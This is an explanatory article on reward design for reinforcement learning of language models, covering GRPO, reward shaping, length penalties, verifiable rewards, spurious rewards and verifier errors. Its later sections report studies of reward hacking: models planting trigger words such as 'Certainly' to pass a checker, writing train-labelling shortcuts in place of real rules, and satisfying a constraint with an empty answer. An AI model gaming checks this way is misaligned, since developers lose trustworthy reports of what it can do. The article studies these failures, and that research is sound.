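# Reward Design for Long Model Outputs: Verifiable Rules, Length Penalties and Similarity to a Reference Solution

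## How does a written rule train a language model?

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a system makes attempts and shifts towards behaviour that scored well. Reward design is the choice of how to score those attempts. For large language models, the score often comes from a short written rule. A program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or runs tests on a piece of code, and returns a number. Developers sometimes adjust that number, for example by lowering it when the output is too long or raising it when the output resembles a known good solution. Companies train reasoning models and coding agents this way, and a single attempt can run to tens of thousands of words but receive only one score.

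### Tokens, policies and rewards

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 in Meta's Llama 3), and the software draws one and appends it to the text. A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before the answer.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) maps the vocabulary of reinforcement learning onto this process. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. The policy is the language model, which turns a state into probabilities for the next action. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the prompt until the model emits an end marker or reaches a maximum length. The reward is a number attached to the rollout, typically zero at every token except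 the last. For a coding agent, which also runs commands and reads files, researchers often treat a whole turn as one action, and the state then includes files and command results that the model did not write.

The number at the end can come from a second neural network. Annotators compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, developers train a reward model to predict those preferences, and the reward model then scores new answers. The alternative is a verifiable reward, which a program called a verifier computes from something checkable. (Yang and colleagues also list a third source, a language model prompted to act as judge.)

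*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's training report for one of the first openly released reasoning models, describes using both rules and learned reward models. On mathematics, code and logic, a rule gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning between the required tags. For general requests, where no program can check the answer, DeepSeek trained a helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses and a safety model on 106,000 labelled prompts. It did not use learned models for the reasoning tasks because it had found them open to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its measured reward in a way that does not serve the intended task. In one run with the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while the policy's results on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, got worse. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the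 1,700 steps in its final stage of training.

A reward model is an approximation fitted to a limited set of examples, and a policy trained against it will drift towards answers that it overrates. A rule that compares two integers is much harder to exploit in this way. However, it applies to far fewer tasks because the result must be checkable, and it can reward faulty reasoning that reaches the correct final number.

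### One step of GRPO

Developers need an algorithm to turn scores into a better model. A common one is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024 and DeepSeek still reports using to train its 2026 model V4-Pro. The older standard method, PPO, trains an extra network to estimate how well each partial output will probably turn out. GRPO drops that network and compares several attempts at the same prompt instead.

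A step begins with sampling. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of the model trained by rules alone, each step took 32 questions and drew 16 rollouts for each, 512 in all, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per rollout that DeepSeek later raised to 65,536. The verifier scores every rollout. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each one, which measures how much better or worse it did than its group:

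Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Finally, the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters. A rollout's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so the update applies the rollout's advantage to every token. A positive advantage makes each token more likely in the context where it appeared, and a negative one makes it less likely. A clipping rule limits how far one batch can move the model. At the usual setting of 20%, a token that starts with probability 0.01 gets no further increase from the update once it reaches 0.012. The next step samples new rollouts from the updated model.

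*DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. If one answer in a group of four to the same problem is right, the rewards are 1, −1, −1 and −1, and their mean is −0.5. The right answer is 1.5 above the mean and each wrong answer is 0.5 below it. The average squared deviation is (2.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.75, and its square root, 0.866, is the standard deviation. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives the right answer an advantage of 1.5 / 0.866 ≈ 1.73 and each wrong answer an advantage of −0.5 / 0.866 ≈ −0.58.

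| Rewards in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, −1, −1 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1, 1, 1, −1 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none in group |

*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) divides by the group size when calculating the standard deviation, and these figures do the same. Software that divides by the group size minus one gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the first row. A rule that assigns rewards of 1 and 0 instead of 1 and −1 produces the same advantages, because subtracting the mean removes any constant offset and dividing by the standard deviation removes any scale factor. Dividing by the standard deviation also has side effects, which matter once a reward has more than one term.

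The model learns nothing from the group in the last row of the table. All four answers are right, so none is better than the average and every advantage is zero. Four wrong answers give the same result. (In versions of GRPO that also penalise drift from a reference copy of the model, the penalty still applies, but the model learns nothing about the task.) Such groups are common for both very hard and very easy prompts. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, a group of 16 answers contains no correct one about 85% of the time. As training goes on, the model also gets every answer right on more and more of the easy prompts. DAPO keeps sampling and discards uniform groups until the batch holds only prompts with mixed results. When this was added as the last of several changes, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 42 to 50.

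### One score for 20,000 tokens

Every token in a rollout gets the rollout's advantage. In the example above, if the right answer ran to 20,000 tokens and included a long false start, the tokens of the false start get 1.73, the same as the step that solved the problem. If the reasoning in one of the wrong answers was sound for 19,000 tokens before the model dropped a minus sign, all the sound reasoning gets −0.58 along with the error. Credit assignment is the task of working out which actions led to the result. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as an open research problem for language models.

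Training still works, at least up to a point, because the errors partly average out. A useful habit, such as checking a result by substitution, appears somewhat more often in right answers than in wrong ones, so over many thousands of rollouts training reinforces it on balance, while irrelevant tokens are pushed in both directions. The updates are noisy, however, and the noise grows with rollout length. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment, puts typical reasoning rollouts between about 500 tokens for school-level problems and more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. Agent rollouts can be much longer. In one set-up for fixing real software issues, they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If a single wrong command at turn 3 makes such a rollout fail, dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty as the command itself. Zhang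 calls the uniform advantage a crude approximation that works for shorter rollouts.

In plain text, one can measure a step's credit directly by cutting the rollout before and after the step, sampling many continuations from each point, and comparing how often they succeed. This multiplies the compute needed for training, since each measured step needs its own batch of continuations. For agents it may not be possible, because the files, web pages or servers involved have to return to exactly the same state. Zhang constructs a small case in which a hidden coin flip determines which of two actions an agent takes, and the task succeeds every time. The first action might always work while the second works only when the coin selects it, or the reverse might be true. Both possibilities fit the record equally well, so no analysis of the text and outcomes can determine even whether the first action's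 contribution is positive or negative.

### Adding to the reward

A single final score gives so little guidance that developers are tempted to add other terms to the basic success reward to guide or speed up learning. This is called reward shaping, and both the practice and its characteristic failure are much older than language models. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle rider and rewarded it for riding towards a goal, without a matching penalty for riding away. The rider circled near its starting point, at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

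Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the failure with a numerical example. Each move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. A move forward then earns 2 and a move back earns −1, so the rider gains 1 by going forward and back, and can repeat this forever.

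The repair is to charge 3 for the move back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general theorem. Let Φ, the potential, be any function that assigns a number to each state. Let γ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the learner multiplies rewards for each step of delay. If the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ has the form

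F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

then whatever policy was best under the original reward is still best under the shaped one, and the other way round. The potential need not be accurate. A poor choice can slow learning down, but it cannot change which behaviour comes out on top.

The reason is a cancellation. Language-model training nearly always sets γ to 1, and then the extra rewards over a rollout of n steps add up to

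[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and only the first and last terms remain. The starting state s₀ is the prompt, which is the same for every rollout. If the final state always has potential zero, the sum is −Φ(s₀) whatever the model wrote. Each policy's expected score shifts by the same constant, so their ranking does not change.

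The condition on the final state matters because, without it, shaping can favor the wrong goal. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Starting from a state of potential zero with γ = 1, a learner collects a total of 1,000 at the first goal and 110 at the second.

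Potential-based shaping can in principle supply the missing information about how much credit each token deserves. If Φ(s) were the model's chance of success from state s, the shaping reward for each token before the last would equal the amount by which that token raised or lowered the chance. Computing this reward requires knowing those chances first. Even then, basic GRPO could not use the signal, because it adds all of a rollout's rewards into one score. The shaping rewards would add the same constant to every score in a group, and subtracting the group's mean would remove it.

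### Why a length penalty or a similarity bonus is different

A length penalty deducts a small amount α for every token, so a rollout of L tokens loses αL. This is not potential-based shaping, because that requires the total to be the same for every rollout from a given prompt, and a rollout of 20,000 tokens loses ten times as much as one of 2,000.

A length penalty can reverse the ranking of two approaches. Suppose a model can solve a problem in 2,000 tokens with an 80% chance of success, or in 20,000 tokens with a 90% chance. With rewards of 1 for success and −1 for failure, the short approach averages 0.6 and the long one 0.8. A penalty of 0.00002 per token lowers these averages to 0.56 and 0.40, so the policy that maximizes reward now uses the short approach, which fails twice as often.

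The length penalty cancels out when it is put into the permitted form. Suppose the potential of a state is −0.00002 times the number of tokens written so far. Each token then lowers the reward by 0.00002, as intended, but the potential has to return to zero at the last step, which gives the learner the whole deduction back. *Length Value Model* (2026) describes a more refined version that uses a trained predictor of the remaining length as the potential. Steps towards an ending earn a small immediate reward, and the total stays fixed. The paper does not train a policy with this construction.

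A similarity bonus has the same defect at the other end of the sum. It depends on how closely the final output matches a reference, which amounts to a potential on the final state that is never set back to zero. For example, a rule might give 1 if a code change passes its tests and 0 if it fails, plus twice its textual similarity (from 0 to 1) to the human developers' change. An original fix that passes with a similarity of 0.2 scores 1.4, while a near copy that omits one essential line fails its tests but scores 1.8 because its similarity is 0.9.

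Extra rewards outside the potential form can still be useful. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, only the potential form is guaranteed not to produce a worse policy, but other extra rewards may do no harm in a particular environment. In the example of the two approaches, the long approach still scores higher if the deduction is below about 0.000011 per token. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers commonly use bonuses outside the potential form although they know these can change the best policy.

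Generating tokens takes time and money, so a developer may willingly give up some accuracy for much shorter answers. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1, a percentage point of accuracy is worth 0.02 in average reward. With a penalty of 0.00002 per token, the model should therefore use at most 1,000 extra tokens to gain one percentage point.

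## What do rule-based rewards check, and what do models learn from them?

For most reasoning models, the basic success reward comes from a program that checks only the end of the output, not the reasoning before it.

### The standard checks

*Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's account of training an open family of models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The reward was 10 if a response passed its check and 0 if it did not. About a quarter of the 30,000 training prompts were school-level word problems, for which the program compared the final number in the response with the known answer. Another quarter were competition problems from the MATH dataset, for which the program used a more forgiving method to extract the answer. The rest were instructions with a constraint, such as a minimum number of words, and each type of constraint had its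 own checking function.

The gains were modest. The 8-billion-parameter version improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on the word problems and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH, but its average over all benchmarks rose by only 0.4 points. The 70-billion-parameter version stayed at 93.5% on the word problems. When the developers let the model drift further from its starting point, the average usually fell. Adding a learned reward model's score to the rule made the results noisier.

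Two months later, *DeepSeek-R1* reported much larger gains from a similar rule. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, where a program could find it. For competition programming, the verifier compiled the code and ran it against a fixed set of test cases. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent in its reasoning, although the reward did not check for them.

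The reward did not mention readability either, and R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its chains of thought. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

A chain of 1,000 words with 900 in the target language gets a language score of 0.9, which DeepSeek added directly to the rest of the reward. This term cannot exceed 1, so if a correct answer earns 1, a correct answer in mixed languages never scores below a wrong one entirely in English. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the term kept the language stable and left the maths score about the same, but the coding score fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding score because people prefer reasoning they can read.

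Comparing two mathematical answers is hard because 1/2, 0.5 and 3/6 are the same number, and a long expression can have dozens of correct forms. *DAPO* avoids most of this difficulty by using a language model to rewrite problems so that the answer is an integer. If the original answer has the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asks for a + b + c, so (3 + √5)/2 becomes 10. The resulting dataset, DAPO-Math-17K, has about 17,000 problems. The rewriting makes parsing errors rare but loses some information, since a model that wrongly arrives at (1 + √7)/2 also answers 10 and is marked correct.

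Some developers make the format a condition of success instead of a separate bonus. Under one such rule, a maths answer scores 1 only if the output has exactly one tag closing the reasoning and exactly one boxed answer, and the verifier finds that answer equivalent to the known one. Any other output scores −1. For short programs, the rule requires one closing tag and one code block, and the code must pass every test within time and memory limits. With DeepSeek's additive reward, a wrong answer in the right tags scores higher than a wrong answer without them, so a model can learn the format before it can solve any problems. The strict rule gives no credit for format alone, but it stops a model from boxing several candidate answers to raise the chance that one is right.

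None of these rules assesses the reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured how much the written reasoning affects the answer and how far it is enough on its own to verify that answer. On some tasks these measures fell during training. On the hardest MATH problems, however, accuracy rose from 0.11 to 0.56, the first measure from 0.23 to 0.51, and the second from 0.23 to 0.42. The paper interprets this to mean that better reasoning tends to appear when the task cannot be solved without it.

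### A recent run: Mellum 2

Current training runs combine many checks. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes an open 12-billion-parameter coding model from the software company JetBrains. It comes in a Thinking variant, which reasons before answering, and an Instruct variant, which answers directly. JetBrains first trained each variant to imitate example responses (supervised fine-tuning), then used RLVR on about 260,000 prompts. For the Thinking variant, 28% of the prompts were maths, 22% code and 21% instruction following, and the rest were puzzles, tool use and factual questions.

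The maths verifier compares answers symbolically and numerically. Another verifier checks that structured output has the required fields. For office tasks, a third replays the model's actions and compares the final state of the calendar or mailbox with the correct one. On JetBrains' own coding tasks, the reward is the fraction of tests passed, so a program that passes eight tests out of ten earns 0.8, whereas an all-or-nothing rule would treat it as a failure. An output that cannot be scored earns zero, but if the verifier is down, the system tries again so that the model does not lose reward for a network fault. A language model judges some free-form answers. Two extra terms discourage overlong outputs and, in the Instruct variant, stray reasoning.

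| Benchmark | Thinking, before and after RLVR | Instruct, before and after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 and 2026 (competition maths) | 20.0 → 58.4 | 29.9 → 41.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 39.9 → 57.6 | 38.9 → 40.9 |
| BFCL v3 (tool use over several turns) | 60.5 → 69.4 | 43.1 → 66.3 |
| IFEval (following checkable instructions) | 69.1 → 76.5 | 69.3 → 75.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (competitive programming) | 75.1 → 69.9 | 30.9 → 37.2 |
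| HarmBench (harmful responses, lower is better) | 12.2 → 20.6 | 8.4 → 23.1 |

The AIME result is the most striking, but it started from an unusually low score. Before RLVR, the Thinking variant did worse on AIME than the Instruct variant, which had no reasoning step. Kojic and colleagues suggest that the model's reasoning in mathematics was poorly calibrated until reinforcement learning gave it practice. Some of the 38-point rise may therefore come from repairing a fault left by the earlier stage. The benchmark is also small, with 60 questions and one deterministic answer to each, so the rise is from 12 correct answers to 35.

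The Thinking variant got worse at competitive programming even though more than a fifth of its training prompts were code. Both variants became more willing to give harmful responses. Kojic and colleagues attribute this to a known tendency of preference optimization to weaken refusals, but that explanation fits poorly because they trained with verifiable rewards and chose not to use a preference model. A simpler possibility is that nothing in the RLVR training preserved the refusals taught by examples in the earlier fine-tuning. None of the six categories of RLVR prompts was about safety, and the developers had removed the penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model. The report does not tie each change to a reward term, so this remains a guess, as does any explanation of the drop on LiveCodeBench.

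### Random and wrong rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the usual explanation for the gains, that the reward separates right answers from wrong ones, by training Alibaba's maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with increasingly bad rewards. Every run used GRPO for 300 steps, and only the rule for giving 1 or 0 changed. The runs also shared the same set of problems, except that the wrong-answer rule used only those on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

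| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer in 64 tries | 27.1 |
| A specific wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip, whatever the output | 21.4 |
| Any boxed answer, right or wrong | 13.8 |

By contrast, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse with the random and wrong rewards. The effect on Qwen also shrank on newer questions. On the 2025 AIME, written after the training data of every model in the study had been collected, the correct-answer reward clearly did better than the other rewards, which changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

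Rewards assigned by coin flip can still teach a model something, even though over many rollouts they push every token up as often as down. In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's clipping rule, which usually stops an update once a token's probability has risen or fallen by 20%. For a token at 0.9, the upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping limits only the decreases. Random rewards therefore tend to make the model do more of what it already does most.

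Before training on spurious rewards, Qwen2.5-Math already reasoned in Python in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, even though it had no way to run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, against 28.0% for the others. After training, the share of answers that used code was above 90%. This increase explains only part of the gain. If both accuracies had stayed the same, moving from 65% code to 90% would have raised the score from 49.4% to about 57.6%, or about 8 of the 21.4 points gained with random rewards. The rest must come from higher accuracy within the two groups of answers.

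A rival explanation is contamination, meaning that the test questions were in the model's original training data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, reports that when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the spurious-reward experiment on newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and found that only correct rewards produced steady gains. The two explanations are compatible, because if a model's strongest tendency on a familiar problem is to recall the answer, clipping would strengthen that tendency too.

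*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looked for memorization inside the network and identified layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. It found the same pattern in the newer Qwen3-8B but not in Llama or OLMo. However, the paper counts a question as leaked whenever the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of the paper's conclusion.

Some evidence also goes against both explanations. *Checking the Checkers* cites work in which the clipping bias was too small to matter and random rewards helped some models outside the Qwen family, which would make the strength of the starting model the deciding factor. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. It also reports that its training problems do not overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's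 listed data. That rules out contaminated training problems, but the contamination argument is mostly about the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping settings and models.

A related problem with format rewards is that a model may know the answer but lose the mark for how it writes it. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) rewarded any answer in valid mathematical notation, whether or not it was right. On a Qwen maths model, this produced about 85% of the total improvement in the first 15 steps and then almost nothing. Averaged over three maths tests, the model's score rose by 15.0 points with the format reward and 16.4 with a correctness reward. The gap was wider for other model families, at 11.7 points against 20.0 for a model based on Llama and 4.1 against 9.3 for one from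 Mistral. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, which had scored 1.0% on MATH-500, reached 27.4% with the format reward and 22.4% with the correctness reward. Such a large jump probably reflects how the model presented its answers before training more than its mathematical ability.

The scoring software can also make it harder to tell what a model has learned. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026), which examines how much of RLVR's gain outside the training domain is only a change in answer format, notes that Qwen2.5-Math's own evaluation code has a fallback for multiple-choice questions. If the extracted answer is not a letter from A to E, the code searches the text for one. Under such a procedure, a model's score can rise or fall even if it chooses the same answer to every question.

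A higher score is therefore weak evidence that a new reward works, especially if the only model tested is a Qwen model and the benchmark is older than the model. Shao and colleagues retested two published methods, one of which trained on a single example, and found that both helped Qwen models but often failed with other models. Repeating the experiment with a random reward requires one more training run and shows how much of the gain comes from the new reward.

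### New ability or better odds?

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR, even with correct rewards and clean tests, teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on those it could already solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using a measure called pass@k. The model tries each problem k times, and the problem counts as solved if at least one attempt is right. Pass@1 is average accuracy. With a large k, the measure shows which problems the model can solve at all.

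Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another 1% of the time. Its pass@1 is 25.5%, but with 256 attempts it almost certainly solves the first and has a 92% chance of solving the second, so its pass@256 is about 96%. If training raises the success rate on the first problem to 90% and lowers it on the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

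Yue and colleagues found this pattern when they compared Qwen and Llama models of up to 32 billion parameters, before and after RLVR, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but the original models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems at k = 128. In one of their own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 fell.

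A model given hundreds of attempts could guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The original model had produced at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of the 25 such word problems it had solved, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. The programming results followed the same trend, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. The original model's correct answers to hard AIME problems were also long and reflective, so the growing use of words like "wait" in DeepSeek-R1-Zero is weaker evidence of a new skill, although Yue and colleagues did not test that model.

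The evidence that the trained model's reasoning was already likely under the original model is thinner, since it comes from 16 responses from each model on only two AIME problems. The loss of range is partly a loss of variety. Sampling from the trained model more randomly, to match the original's variety, improved its pass@k slightly, but it remained lower than the original's. Changing the training algorithm also made little difference. All six algorithms tested, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, left pass@1 more than 40 points below the original model's pass@256. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did raise the whole pass@k curve.

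GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail, so each step raises the probability only of solutions the model could already produce. Over thousands of steps, though, habits learned on easier problems could let the model solve harder ones it previously couldn't. Yue and colleagues leave open whether longer training, better exploration or multi-turn tasks would change their result.

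*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) offers evidence that reinforcement learning can expand the set of problems a model can solve. Cursor, which makes a code editor, started from Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters, and trained it first on more code and then by reinforcement learning on realistic software tasks. On tasks held out from training, both average performance and best-of-K performance (the best of K attempts) rose throughout reinforcement learning. Cursor concludes that the model became able to solve new problems, as well as becoming more consistent.

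Cursor plots this result but gives no figures for it in the text, and it comes from a single run by a company describing its own product. Whether it contradicts the earlier finding depends partly on K, the number of attempts, because Yue and colleagues' trained models were also ahead when K was small. The set-ups also differ in ways that could matter. Composer 2 is more than 30 times larger in total parameters than Yue and colleagues' models, and it can run commands and react to the results. It also never trained on the same prompt twice, whereas Yue and colleagues' own runs drew on a pool of 2,000 problems. The evidence for sharpening is much clearer for small models on short maths and coding problems than for large agents. Comparing Composer 2 with its starting point at several hundred attempts per task would help to settle the question for large agents.

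## What happens when the checker accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones?

A verifier can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form (a false negative) or accept an incorrect one (a false positive). The harm depends less on how often these errors happen than on whether the model can learn to cause them.

### Random errors

Suppose the verifier errs at random, accepting a wrong answer with probability α and rejecting a right one with probability β. If the policy answers correctly with probability p, then p(1 − β) of its outputs are right and accepted, and (1 − p)α are wrong and accepted. With a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, these add up to

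expected reward = α + (1 − α − β) × p

As long as the checker's two error rates, α and β, add up to less than 1, a more accurate policy still earns more on average. The errors do not change which policy is best, but they shrink the difference in reward between policies. If both error rates are 20%, ten extra percentage points of accuracy raise the expected reward by 0.06 instead of 0.10. When α + β = 1, every policy earns the same on average, and above 1, wrong answers earn more than right ones on average.

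The formula gives an average, and the noise around it can be severe on hard problems. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers, about ten of every eleven rewards go to wrong answers. If the verifier instead rejects 10% of right answers and makes no other mistakes, every reward goes to a right answer, although 1 − α − β is 0.9 in both cases. This may explain why, in the coding experiments in *Checking the Checkers* with α + β at 0.7, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives. The score with a clean verifier was 20.8.

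Moderate random error in the checker often does little damage to training. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, while randomly corrupting the rewards. With error rates of up to 20%, the validation reward stayed within one percentage point of that from training with uncorrupted rewards, and at 30% it was within about two. They caution that their confidence intervals include larger losses and that the results do not establish a general threshold.

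Other results are less reassuring. *Checking the Checkers* covers work in which Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of the questions were flipped, where the formula predicts only slower learning. In the same work, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with 40% flipped, against 75.9% with none. This is weak evidence of tolerance, since a related Qwen model gained 21 points on the same benchmark from coin-flip rewards. In another set of experiments, which fixed the length of training, penalised drift and left out GRPO's clipping rule, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points.

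### Right answers marked wrong

Rule-based maths checkers err mostly by rejecting right answers. According to *Checking the Checkers*, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but on average they reject 7% to 14% of correct ones. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers. An audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5% were correct, usually rejected because of their language, formatting or notation. Four configurations of widely used maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference.

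Replacing the rule with a language model does not necessarily help. On MATH-500, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model checker rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The factor 1 − α − β is about 0.90 for the rule and 0.50 for the model, so if the errors were random, the rule would give a signal almost twice as strong.

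These errors, however, depend on how the answer is written rather than on chance, so a model can limit the damage by learning to write differently. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and planted specific errors in an otherwise perfect verifier. When the verifier rejected right answers that contained a common piece of mathematical formatting, the models dropped the formatting and eventually scored about as well as with a clean verifier. When it rejected right answers in English, a model learned to answer in Chinese.

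### Wrong answers that always pass

A model can also learn to trigger false positives, and α then changes during training, although the formula treats it as constant. Suppose attempts to solve the problem succeed 60% of the time, and the verifier also accepts any answer that contains a certain phrase. If the untrained model uses the phrase once in a thousand answers, an audit of its outputs would find a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. A policy that always uses the phrase earns the full reward on every answer, right or wrong, and has a false-positive rate of 100%.

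Egashira and colleagues made the verifier accept any output containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it at the start and then reasoned mostly correctly. When it was "python", they wrote Python-like code, which they could not run, and then gave an arbitrary number. *Checking the Checkers* reports accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a clean verifier. Writing "Certainly" does not interfere with arithmetic, but once nearly every output passes, the rewards within each group are uniform and the model stops learning. With "python", the reward also reinforced a bad way of calculating. The models did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

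The overall error rate did not predict these outcomes. One verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer caused a collapse. A version that accepted them on both sides made more errors but caused only a plateau. Accepting near misses on only one side presumably shifts the answers away from the true value.

### Listing the trains instead of finding the rule

Those loopholes were artificial. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied one that a reasonable verifier design leaves open. Each task describes some trains and their cars, labels each train eastbound or westbound, and asks for a logical rule that explains the labels. In a minimal case, train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west. A valid rule is that trains with a red car go east. The verifier applies the submitted rule to the trains and checks whether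 the resulting labels are correct, rather than comparing text, because the same rule can be written in many ways. The statement "train0 is eastbound" also passes this check, although it contains no rule.

Helff and colleagues check for such shortcuts by testing the same output again after renaming the objects. For example, train0 becomes t1 and its car becomes c1, but the car is still red. A rule about red cars still gives the right labels, but a statement about train0 fails because no train now has that name. An output counts as a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails after the renaming.

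The test set had 1,000 tasks at 20 levels of difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini produced more shortcuts the more it reasoned, but it also found more real rules:

| GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort | Tasks solved with a real rule | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Low | about 55% | 0 |
| Medium | about 68% | 32 |
| High | about 80% | 84 |

The models tested produced 40 shortcuts on the ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones. GPT-5 nano, a small model, produced about three quarters of them, but nearly all of the other models' shortcuts were also on the harder levels. Some shortcuts were made to look like rules. For example, GPT-5 wrote one in which a train goes east if it has any car from a list of named cars.

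The comparison between models is weak evidence about what causes the shortcuts. The GPT-4 and Ministral models, which Helff and colleagues class as trained without RLVR, took none, but neither did two of the three OLMo models trained with it. The third, OLMo 3.1, had a longer run of reinforcement learning than its predecessor and took 13. The training method of OpenAI's models is only presumed.

Helff and colleagues provide better evidence from a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps and changed only the verifier. One copy was rewarded by the original check and the other by the check with renamed objects, each with a maximum reward of 10. For the copy trained with the original check, scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the training reward kept rising while the score after renaming levelled off,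 and the gap reached about 3.5 points by the end. For the other copy, the gap stayed near zero. The weak check therefore caused the shortcuts, at least in this model. All of the tasks come from one family of logic puzzles, so the experiment does not show how often verifiers for mathematics or code allow similar shortcuts.

### Meeting the constraint and ignoring the request

A check can also work exactly as intended and still miss most of the task, as with constraint checks like those in *Tulu 3*. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request with the added constraint that the response contain exactly five numbers. The model answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passes the check. Language-model judges scored this answer 2.00 on a scale of 1 to 10, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the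 same request without the constraint.

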